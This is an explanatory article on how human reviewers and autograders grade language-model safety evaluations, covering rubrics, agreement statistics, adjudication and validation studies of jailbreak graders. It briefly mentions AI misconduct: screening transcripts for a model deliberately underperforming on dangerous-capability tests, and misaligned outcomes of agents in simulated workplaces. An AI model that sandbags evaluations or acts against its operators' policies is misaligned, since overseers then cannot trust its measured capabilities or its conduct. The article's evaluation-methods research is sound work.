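# Human Review in Language Model Safety Evaluations: When It Makes the Results More Reliable and How to Measure It

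## What a safety evaluation grades, and where people take part

A safety evaluation of a language model tests whether the model gives harmful help or behaves harmfully. The evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, grades the responses and combines the grades into a score or a finding. The developer considers the result when deciding whether to release the model. Other language models now do much of the grading. Human review is the work that people still do: writing the grading rules, grading some responses, checking some of the automated grades and judging what the score means.

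### From prompt to release decision

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will help with fraud. One prompt asks for a text message that impersonates a bank to get a customer's password. The model may refuse, explain in general terms how such scams work, or write the message. A grader then applies a rubric, the written rules for grading a response. The rubric might count a response as harmful only if a scammer could send it with little further work. The general explanation is safe under that rubric but harmful under a stricter one.

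The harmful rate is the share of responses that are harmful across a few thousand prompts. When the prompts are attacks, worded to get past a model's training to refuse, researchers call this share the attack success rate. In *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey of the field, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on what counts as a successful attack, so two papers can report the same metric but measure different things. Some evaluations score responses on a scale instead of labeling them harmful or safe. StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden questions, gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is.

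If the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, the grader needs the transcript, which is the full record of the run, including messages, tool calls and results. Even the transcript may not be enough. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, where the grader needs to check whether the reservation is in the database.

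Published scores often give the percentage of responses that were safe rather than harmful. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 points) of single requests that break the company's rules, so about 1.2% of its responses were harmful. Such figures depend heavily on the choice of prompts. For the main safety benchmark in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI picked conversations that its existing models were handling poorly and ran them without the product's outer safeguards, so the error rates do not estimate what ordinary users encounter.

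Developers then use the score to decide what to do next. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes how developers test, fix and test again before they decide on release. If a score is wrong, developers can end up fixing something that works, or stop testing and fixing too early.

### Why autograders took over the grading

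An autograder, also called an "LLM judge" or "autorater", is a language model or trained classifier that grades another model's output. The most obvious reason to use one is the volume of output to grade. The benchmarks that Liu and colleagues list range from 160 to 425,000 prompts. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, used GPT-4o as the autograder and had eighteen bilingual annotators label 3,000 responses, a 5% sample, which implies a total of about 60,000.

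People also cost more, and specialists much more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist, on labelling tasks that can take several hours each. Searching each response for a phrase such as "Sorry" and counting a match as a refusal is cheaper than using either people or language models, but Liu and colleagues report that such rules pass harmful answers that contain the phrase.

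Safety review can distress the people who do it. The annotators for *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) got a content warning, access to mental health support and an extra stipend for safety work, and they could skip any item they found distressing. Anthropic writes wellness standards into its contracts with the platforms that supply its crowd workers, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Letting reviewers skip items is decent, but if they skip the worst ones, the responses with human labels are no longer a fair sample of the batch.

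### The jobs left for people

People enter at five points. They write the rubric, make reference labels, review selected cases, audit at random and sign off the conclusion.

Whoever writes the rubric decides what the score measures, and a mistake in it affects every graded response. Anthropic's test of a good task is that two experts in the subject would independently reach the same verdict. Results on CORE-Bench, a capability benchmark, show how much the grading rules can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After the repairs, and with a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score was 95%.

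A reference label is a human verdict that the evaluator checks other grades against. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested whether rewording a harmful request changes a model's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every response, and one person labelled 185 of them without seeing its grades. Hiding the grades guards against anchoring, where an AI's suggested verdict influences a reviewer's own judgement. But reviewers of harmful content often disagree, and with only one annotator, nobody can tell whether a second would have agreed.

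Targeted review sends people the cases where their verdict is likely to matter most. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for that model. To check whether the model had refused or deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts for signs of this. A researcher followed up by hand on every transcript with a nonzero score for underperformance, or at least 3 out of 10 for anything concerning. This saves the researcher time, but a transcript that Sonnet 4.5 wrongly scored as clean would not reach them this way.

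A random audit covers that gap because people grade randomly chosen cases regardless of the autograder's grade, so a wrongly cleared response is as likely to be reviewed as any other. Anthropic advises that occasional human review is enough once a grading system is robust. An audit is one way for a team to check whether its system is robust, and whether it remains so when the model under test changes.

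Signing off on a model requires judging all the evidence together, because a count of harmful responses can't settle whether the model crosses a risk threshold. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic draws on automated evaluations, attacks by outside experts, third-party assessments and, for some models, trials of how much the model helps people. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it treated Claude Opus 5 as if it had.

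These jobs differ from approving an AI's actions in live use. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a policy on when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase, and its internal monitoring pages staff who can halt a workload. A reviewer's mistake makes the evaluation results inaccurate rather than letting a bad action through. An evaluation can also test the approval policy itself. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, showing GPT-5.6 Sol the policy cut misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and those outcomes still had to be graded.

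### One batch of 2,000 responses

To define the measures, suppose a model answers 2,000 prompts, and careful human labelling establishes that 200 of the responses are harmful. The autograder flags 300 responses as harmful.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autograder flags the response | 180 | 120 (false alarms) | 300 |
| Autograder does not flag it | 20 (misses) | 1,680 | 1,700 |
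| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

A false alarm, or false positive, is a flagged response whose reference label is safe. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful response that the autograder does not flag. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the autograder flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe responses that it does not flag, here 1,680 of 1,800, or 93.3%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, here 180 of 300, or 60%. Precision is much lower than the other two because safe responses outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces 120 false alarms.

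Autograder and reference labels agree on 1,860 responses, or 93%. That sounds better than it is, since an autograder that never flagged anything would agree on 90%. Kappa, or Cohen's kappa in full, allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. People call 10% of the batch harmful and the autograder 15%. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would say "harmful" on 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of responses and "safe" on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%, which makes 78% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most there could be:

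(0.93 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.68

The grader that never flags anything scores zero. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly called "substantial agreement", so many papers would treat this autograder as validated.

The autograder nevertheless gives a harmful rate of 15% when the true rate is 10%. Its 120 false alarms raise the count and its 20 misses lower it, so the total is 100 responses too high. If the developer had set a ceiling of 12% for release, the model would meet it, but the autograder's score would be above it. Agreement and kappa don't reveal this problem because neither shows whether false alarms outnumber misses.

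Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. They write it for the share of correct answers; with "harmful" in place of "correct" it becomes:

expected reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

With the batch's figures, that is 0.833 × 10% + 6.7% = 15%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 40%. This autograder overstates harm below that rate and understates it above. The overstatement is largest relative to the true rate for the safest models. At a true rate of 1%, close to the rate Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.1, an autograder with this sensitivity and specificity would produce a rate of 7.5%.

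Kappa also depends on the harmful rate. With sensitivity and specificity fixed, kappa is about 0.83 in a batch that is half harmful, 0.68 at 10% and 0.20 at 1%. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe compliance, but its human-labelled subset deliberately oversampled unsafe outcomes, so the value may not hold for the full set.

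Reliability is whether repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity is whether it measures the intended thing. If the autograder flags the same 300 responses on a second run, it is reliable but still five points off. A second autograder with the same tendencies would reproduce the error. Validity also depends on whether the prompts resemble real use, which no regrading can change. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings of the test.

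When an evaluator compares two models, a constant bias cancels only if the autograder errs in the same way on both. Say the developer retrains the model, and the new version writes in a style that sets off 60 fewer false alarms, while 200 responses remain harmful and the misses stay at 20. The reported rate falls from 15% to 12%, but the model is no safer. Lee and colleagues warn that some published improvements may be of this kind. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that even a corrected comparison can get the direction of the difference wrong, with high apparent confidence, when the evaluator measures the autograder's errors once and applies the same correction to both models. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, demonstrates a false finding from a real autograder that had passed its check against people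 at "substantial agreement". In Arawjo's simulations of numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was often highest where agreement was "almost perfect". Neither paper is about safety scores in particular, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

How well human review corrects the five-point error depends on which responses people read. If each response takes three minutes, reading all 2,000 takes 100 hours and costs $50,000 at the oncologist's rate. This removes the error entirely, but the autograder then saves no work. Reading only the 300 flagged responses takes 15 hours. It removes the false alarms but not the 20 misses, so the reported rate becomes 9%, which is slightly too low. Finding those misses means searching 1,700 unflagged responses, of which one in 85 is harmful. Reading 200 responses drawn at random from the whole batch takes 10 hours and gives an unbiased estimate, but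 that estimate could easily fall anywhere from 6% to 14%. Statistical corrections combine a random sample like this with the autograder's 2,000 grades to get a narrower range for the same hours, provided that the human labels are good enough to serve as the reference.

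## Making human labels that can serve as the reference

In the batch of 2,000 responses, careful labelling had already established that 200 were harmful, but a real evaluator has to produce those labels. To do this, the evaluator defines harm in writing, chooses reviewers, trains and tests them, and has at least two people label each response without seeing the autograder's grade. The evaluator then measures how often the reviewers agreed, settles the disputed cases and keeps every original vote with the final label.

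Published papers often leave out some details of how people made the labels. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people graded long generated texts. About half gave the graders' guidelines, 46% reported how much the graders agreed, and about 30% explained how disagreements were settled. The review gave credit for any mention of these details, so complete reporting is probably rarer than these figures.

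### Fixing the definition of harm

Suppose a user asks how to break into a certain car, and the model describes a method that wouldn't open it. A rubric that grades willingness to comply labels this response harmful because the model should have refused, while a rubric that grades usable harm labels it safe because the method doesn't work. Both labels are correct under their own rubrics. The first shows whether the model's training to refuse held up, and the second shows what the user could do with the answer. A more knowledgeable version of the model that was just as willing could give a method that works, which both rubrics would label harmful. StrongREJECT's ratings of how specific and convincing an answer is fall between the two rubrics, since a wrong answer can be both specific and convincing.

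In 2025, OpenAI moved from judging the request towards judging the response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an older policy on illicit behavior under which the model was to refuse if the prompt sought instructions for wrongdoing or came too close to doing so. The newer policy depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not detailed, targeted help. The request still matters only when the user states a clear intent to harm. The model should then refuse even if the information itself would otherwise be allowed, so a reviewer who applies this policy has to read the prompt too.

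The same study indicates how many labels can depend on the definition. One autograder labelled responses safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. Another, which did not have the policy, rated how much harm a response could do. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the second autograder rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older model. An evaluator who counted only moderate and high harm would relabel about 85% of GPT-5's unsafe responses and 57% of o3's as safe, which would change the gap between the two models as well as the totals.

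OpenAI also hired outside reviewers, who judged without the policy. For each of 2,000 prompts on illicit behavior, three to five people compared two anonymous responses in random order and scored each from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). Counting scores of 2 and 3 as safe, GPT-5 had a safe rate of 90% and o3 had 85%. The autograder also put GPT-5 ahead, and OpenAI calls the two results consistent. But the same ranking is little evidence of agreement on individual responses. Two graders who each call 10% of a batch harmful would agree on only 80% of it if they picked entirely different responses. Yuan and colleagues report no agreement figure among the reviewers or between them and the autograder.

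Labels made this way help check whether a company's policy matches what other people regard as harmful. They are a poor reference for an autograder that applies the policy, because a mismatch could come from the autograder's error or from a difference between the policy and the reviewer's own standard.

The evaluator also has to decide how much context reviewers see. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with one context that makes answering it safe and another that makes answering it unsafe. A reviewer who saw only the query could not tell which case applied.

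### Choosing and training reviewers

The right reviewers depend on what they have to judge. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, arrange labelling tasks on a scale from plain observation to personal judgement. Almost anyone can label whether a response contains a street address, which is close to plain observation. A rubric can mostly define what counts as a message a scammer could send with little further work, though it helps if reviewers know about scams. Whether a joke is demeaning depends on the reader's own experience, and for such questions Kraus and Kroll recommend recruiting people who resemble the system's users.

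Training takes longer than many evaluators allow for. Mei and colleagues spent three weeks training three graders for their review. The graders studied the written definitions, labelled ten papers alone, discussed their disagreements one-on-one with the lead authors, and labelled five more. The authors rewrote unclear definitions along the way. The graders then matched the lead authors on 81% of the yes/no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. That is only moderate agreement, even though most of these questions were about whether a paper mentioned something. A model summary later in the paper gives different figures for the same questions, 73% and 0.54. Because training hadn't removed all the errors, one of the lead authors also rechecked 105 of the papers that other people had graded.

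Researchers keep testing raters during the real work. Kraus and Kroll put a control question in a survey of 86 people and excluded the six who failed it. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people rate 350 chatbot conversations, then removed 19 for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Removing people because they often disagree with the others is much riskier than removing them for such signs of carelessness, since it can delete a minority view and is bound to raise the agreement figure.

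At least two reviewers then label each response independently. They should not see the model's name or the autograder's grade, which could anchor them. Among the papers in Mei and colleagues' review that reported the number of graders, three was the most common. A third reviewer breaks ties on yes/no labels but raises the cost of reviewing by half.

### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa compares two graders. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, including when each person labels only some of the responses:

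alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how often two labels on the same response differ. Chance disagreement is how often two labels would differ if drawn at random from the labels for all responses. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when labels agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two reviewers label 200 responses drawn from the batch. They agree that 14 are harmful and 174 are safe, and they disagree on the other 12. Observed disagreement is 12/200, or 6%. Of the 400 labels, 40 are "harmful", so two labels drawn at random differ about 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.18 ≈ 0.67.

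The two reviewers agree on 94% of the sample, but how the other 12 responses are counted could determine whether the model is released. If a response counts as harmful only when both reviewers say so, the harmful rate is 7%, which is under the developer's ceiling of 12%. If one vote is enough, the rate rises to 13% and exceeds the ceiling. This six-point difference between voting rules is larger than the autograder's error on this batch, which was five points.

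When reviewers give scores rather than yes/no labels, alpha can weight each disagreement by its size. With the usual squared weights, a 0 against a 3 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is another common choice for scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between reviewers + leftover variance)

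Variance between reviewers arises when one reviewer is consistently harsher than another. Some versions of the ICC leave this variance out. If one reviewer scores three responses 0, 1 and 2 and another scores them 1, 2 and 3, those versions give a perfect 1, while the version in the formula gives 0.67. Leaving the variance out is fine if the evaluator only wants to rank responses. But when scores of 2 or higher are labeled safe, a reviewer's harshness can change the label, so the evaluator needs the version in the formula.

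An ICC may also describe the average of several reviewers' scores. If a single reviewer's scores have an ICC of 0.5, the average of four reviewers' scores has an ICC of 0.8, even though no individual reviewer is more reliable. Readers therefore need to know which version of the ICC a paper reports.

### What a low value means

Low agreement can come from careless reviewers, a vague rubric, or real disagreement about what is harmful. Mei and colleagues warn that the agreement figure doesn't separate these causes. Like kappa, the figure also depends on how rare the harm is, which makes some low values look worse than they are.

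In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES)* by Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026), for example, two people graded 118 conversations with an assistant that Westminster City Council in London was testing for its public website. Their agreement (alpha) was at least 0.97 on toxicity, relevance, refusals and whether the user's messages contained risky, harmful or toxic content. It was 0.72 on fluency. It was only about 0.65 on conciseness and on the item that would matter most in a safety evaluation, whether the assistant's own messages contained risky, harmful or toxic content.

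The graders' lower agreement about the assistant seems more likely to come from the rarity of its misbehavior than from the vague word "risky". They applied the same wording to the users' messages and agreed almost perfectly. Some testers wrote hostile messages on purpose, but an autograder later passed the assistant on 98.6% of 865 conversations. If each grader flagged three of the 118 conversations and they had two in common, they would agree on 98% of conversations, but the two disputed cases would lower alpha to 0.66. An evaluator who gets a value like this should read the disputed cases before rewriting the rubric.

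Agreement between people also depends on how the evaluator picks the cases. In Kraus and Kroll's survey, people judged whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.21). The questions came from PRISM, a dataset chosen for its value-laden and controversial questions, and the survey used only those on which two classifiers had disagreed, which left out the easy ones.

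Reading disputes also helps separate the other causes. A careless reviewer tends to disagree with everyone, or with their own earlier label when shown the same response again. When the rubric is vague, disputes cluster around one kind of response, and the reviewers' explanations show that they read the same rule differently. If reviewers agree on what the response says and what the rule means but still give different verdicts, the disagreement is probably real. These causes are easier to tell apart if reviewers write down their reasons, as OpenAI's did.

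### What discussion and adjudication can repair

The most detailed recent evidence on settling disagreements comes from a task related to safety grading. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark built at Anthropic that measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers took part, and four scored each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and saying how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

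Baig and colleagues transcribed the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement, so the shares are approximate. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Another 5% came from uncertainty over how far a proposal had to answer its prompt, which is a gap in the rubric. But 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what makes a proposal good. Discussion can fix a misreading quickly, but it helps much less when two people understand each other and weigh things differently.

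Discussion alone did not improve agreement. The study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This is sensible, since two people who have just talked may agree only because one gave way. Agreement with the other pair was 53% before discussion and 49% after, both close to chance. It looked better only where researchers reported strong confidence, at 59% before and 68% after. The 68% figure comes from 65 of the 353 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 points either way.

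The benchmark includes only strong-confidence judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, with a limit on how often one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals. Estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77% when the comparison scores are drawn at random from the other discussion pair, and 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. So even on cases selected for being clear, another expert would disagree with roughly one label in five.

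Keeping only the labels that reviewers are confident about is reasonable for a benchmark, but not for measuring a harmful rate, because the responses they are unsure about are also part of the batch. An autograder tested only on the confident labels will look better than it is, and a harmful rate computed from those labels won't describe the whole batch.

Safety labelling more often uses adjudication, in which a third person, preferably more expert, decides the disputed cases. In the sample of 200, an adjudicator who found six of the 12 disputed responses harmful would bring the rate to 10%, the true figure. Adjudication works well when one reviewer overlooked a sentence or lacked a fact. If the rubric caused the disagreement, the evaluator has to rewrite the rule and relabel the earlier cases under it, so that the batch doesn't mix labels made under two definitions.

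An adjudicator who sees only disputes never sees the cases where both reviewers made the same mistake. If neither reviewer knows enough chemistry to recognize a workable recipe, both call it safe and the wrong label enters the reference set. A specialist can catch these mistakes by reviewing a random sample of the cases on which the reviewers agreed. Specialists aren't a final authority either, and clinicians in particular often disagree with each other.

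### Agreement without correctness

A common objection to agreement figures is that people can agree and still be wrong. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times in October 2026, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam gives the example of a chatbot that explains a government scheme correctly but leaves out the application deadline. If the rubric covers only accuracy, every reviewer can pass the answer, and the citizen who relies on it misses the deadline.

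Pushing for agreement can make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell how UCLA researchers classified television programmes by violence, using definitions strict enough to produce high agreement. The scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series. The coders applied the rules consistently, but the rules did not match what viewers mean by violence. A safety rubric can fail in the same way if it replaces the question "could someone use this?" with a checklist of forbidden words.

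The objection is right that high agreement proves little, but low agreement can show that labels are too poor to use as a reference. If each response has one correct label, at least one reviewer is wrong in every dispute, so two reviewers' average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. In the sample of 200, the 12 disputes mean at least six wrong labels per reviewer on average, in a set with only 20 harmful responses. To show that labels are good enough, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel, such as cases with known answers or a specialist's check of whether the instructions work.

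### Majority votes and the votes behind them

That calculation assumes that each item has one correct label. This may not be true for some harms, and in those cases settling every disagreement loses information. Under a majority vote, five reviewers who split 3–2 produce the same label as five who all agree. CASE-Bench has about 21 votes per item and gives a model credit for matching the majority, so an 11–10 split counts as much as 21–0.

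DICES was an early attempt to keep each rater's vote. After removing some raters, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 ratings for each of the 350 conversations, from raters recruited across age and ethnic groups in the United States. Each conversation also has a label from a trust-and-safety expert. Users can compare groups or compute the majority rating within any group.

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used these votes to test GPT-4, a model now long superseded. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the share of raters who called a conversation unsafe. When the ratings were reduced to yes/no verdicts, the correlation was 0.59, higher than that of about four in five individual raters. GPT-4 accepted 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It called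 21 conversations unsafe that most raters accepted, usually because the chatbot had said something biased or had failed to condemn a user's bias. Most of these differences look like disagreements over the definition of safety, which averaging ratings would not settle.

Ratings also differed between demographic groups. Movva and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of DICES in which white men were more likely to rate conversations safe, and Latino and multiracial raters were more likely to rate them unsafe. They could not establish whether GPT-4 agreed more with any group, because even 350 conversations with more than a hundred raters left too much uncertainty. Individual raters' agreement with GPT-4 also varied about as much within a group as across the whole panel, so balancing a panel by race and gender does not guarantee that it covers the range of opinion. GPT-4 could not stand in for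 missing reviewers either, since it failed to predict which group would find a conversation more unsafe.

Keeping every vote means keeping some mistakes. Kraus and Kroll propose removing as much noise as possible through training, pilots and checks, then treating disagreement according to the task. The evaluator should adjudicate to find the right answer when the question is whether a fraud message would work, but when it is whether a joke is demeaning, the split in votes may itself be the finding.

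An autograder that outputs a probability can then be scored against the split in reviewers' verdicts. Among other measures, Kraus and Kroll suggest cross-entropy, which penalizes a grader for putting too little probability on verdicts that reviewers gave. If 60% of reviewers call a response harmful, an autograder that outputs 60% and one that outputs 99% both match the majority label, but the first has a cross-entropy of 0.67 and the second 1.85 (lower is better).

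A release decision usually still needs a single rate of harmful responses, so someone has to choose how many votes make a response harmful. Tallam argues that when reviewers disagree over priorities, the institution should decide rather than a majority of hired annotators. That seems right for safety scores. Counting a response as harmful when a third of reviewers object protects minorities better than a simple majority rule does, but it also raises the rate, so the developer should choose the rule before seeing the results. If the evaluator keeps the original votes, anyone who prefers another rule can recompute the rate without relabelling the batch.

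## Checking autograders against people on harmful requests

Once an evaluator has reference labels, they run the autograder on the same responses and count its false alarms and misses. Researchers who tested autograders this way on harmful requests got very different results. Several found that the autograder matched people on about nine responses in ten. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and the Canadian institute Mila, found that four autograders were right only slightly more than half the time. Much of this difference comes from which responses people labelled, and the rest from how the models write, what language they write in, how the rubric defines harm and which autograder does the grading.

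### A result close to chance

The Munich and Mila researchers drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They gave these to four open-weight models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3-32B), both directly and through four attacks (GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR). A fine-tuned autograder from StrongREJECT scored every response from 0 to 1. People labelled only the responses that scored above 0.5, because most attack attempts fail and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget.

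That left 6,642 responses. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves, and workers hired through the company Labelbox labelled the other 4,272 after passing a quiz of ten examples. Reviewers scored each response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. They graded willingness to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. When the researchers rechecked 90 of the hired workers' labels, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-safe verdicts. Labelling errors at that rate are much too rare to explain the results below.

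Four other autograders then graded the responses: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the main comparison, the researchers cut the set to 2,746 responses, half harmful and half safe for each pairing of model and attack, so that guessing would score 50%. The paper gives the average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On direct requests, HarmBench's classifier scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% on the larger Gemma model's. Each pairing has only about 137 responses on average, so its score has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and some of the variation between models and attacks is probably noise.

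An autograder can perform badly just because its threshold is in the wrong place, for example if it flags everything above 0.5 when 0.8 would separate harmful responses from safe ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving the threshold would not have helped much.

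Agreement among the autograders was no guide to correctness either. The researchers measured it with a concordance score, where *p* is the share of autograders that call a response harmful:

concordance = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With four autograders, a 4–0 vote scores 1, a 3–1 vote 0.19 and a 2–2 vote 0. On several requests the autograders were nearly unanimous and still mostly wrong. Their errors were also correlated. One autograder was right on only 17% of the responses that the other three all got wrong. If the autograders had erred independently, it would have been right on about half of them, as it was on the rest of the set.

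The researchers built two datasets from these results. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one of the four autograders graded correctly, and is meant for testing future autograders. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the autograders were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the requests using the same labels they used to measure the improvement. Dropping the other 59 requests also changes what the benchmark measures. If autograders are less accurate on subtle propaganda than on explicit violence, as the researchers suspect, a benchmark of requests that are easy to grade will contain too little propaganda.

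### How selection produces a coin flip

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, says in its abstract that autograder performance "often" falls to near chance. Its conclusion makes the stronger claim that autograders are, on average, "no better than a random coin flip". People saw only responses that another autograder had already flagged, so neither statement describes an autograder's accuracy over a whole evaluation.

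The autograder agrees with the reference labels on 93% of the batch of 2,000 responses. Suppose people had labelled only the 300 responses it flagged, and the evaluator had balanced them by keeping all 120 safe ones and 120 of the 180 harmful ones. The autograder would be right on only half of these 240 responses, because it flagged them all. Its grades would be the same, but this sample leaves out the 1,680 safe responses that it graded correctly.

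None of the four autograders in the study was used as the filter, so the selection did not force their scores down to 50%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the filter's, they would have done about as well on these responses as on any others. Their low scores suggest that they tend to make mistakes on the same responses as the filter. This is the best-supported finding in the study, and it is a problem for anyone who plans to check one autograder's flags with another autograder.

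Nobody labelled the responses that scored 0.5 or below, so the study can't show how many harmful responses the filter missed. It also tested the other four autograders only on harmful responses that the filter had caught.

The researchers give the harmful share of the labelled set as 78%, but their counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 safe, or 22% harmful. The two percentages are evidently swapped, since the researchers also report that labels become less common at each step from 1 to 5. The filter's precision on this set was therefore 22%, and the most common label among the responses it flagged was an explicit refusal.

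Precision falls when harm is rare, so a precision of 22% doesn't prove that the filter was unusually bad. If only 2% of responses were harmful, the autograder from the batch, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93.3%, would also have a precision of about 22%. Harm may well have been that rare in much of the data, because Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them fail.

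Low precision can greatly inflate success rates under the usual scoring rule, which counts an attack as successful if the autograder flags any of its attempts. With a specificity of 93.3%, ten safe responses have a 50% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and fifty have a 97% chance, if the errors are independent. An attack that makes more attempts can therefore score higher without eliciting more harm. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate by the autograder's count, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the autograder's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request rather than stopping at the first. This helps if the false alarms are scattered, but not if the autograder wrongly flags every response to a particular request.

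### Validations that found high agreement

Three papers check the autograders they used and report enough detail to calculate both kinds of error. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops a defense for audio-language models, which take spoken requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests a training method that orders examples from easy to hard. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tests whether changing the language or tense of a harmful request changes a model's answer.

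| Study | Responses people labelled | Agreement (kappa) | False alarms | Misses | Autograder's harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 500, spread over five models, with and without the defense | 90.8% (0.81) | 43 | 3 | Too high |
| Kumar and colleagues | 200, of which the autograder flagged half | 93.0% (0.86) | 1 | 13 | Too low |
| Said and Sani | 270, drawn at random from 1,440 | 86.7% (0.69) | 10 | 26 | Too low |
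| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, filter only | 6,642, all flagged | 22% | 5,205 | Not measured | Too high on flagged responses |

The kappa values for Kumar and colleagues and for Said and Sani come from the counts. In the first two studies, the annotators saw neither the autograder's label nor which model or version wrote the response.

The table also shows that selection can't fully explain the conflict. Precision is measured only on flagged responses, so it lets us compare the results on the same kind of case. It was 81% for Lin and colleagues, 94% for Said and Sani and 99% for Kumar and colleagues, but 22% for the filter. Much of this range could be due to differences in how rare harm was, but the autograders and the responses also differed.

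Lin and colleagues argue that their autograder's errors make its attack success rates an upper bound. This is true in their sample, where the autograder called 45.2% of responses harmful and people called 37.2% harmful. But the sample's false alarm rate can't apply to all of the paper's results. The autograder flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people called safe, or 13.7%. At that rate, a model that never did anything harmful would appear to have an attack success rate of 13.7%, yet the paper reports 0.58% and 0% for two defended models on one set of prompts. Either false alarms were much rarer on those prompts, or the sample contained an unusually large share of flagged responses.

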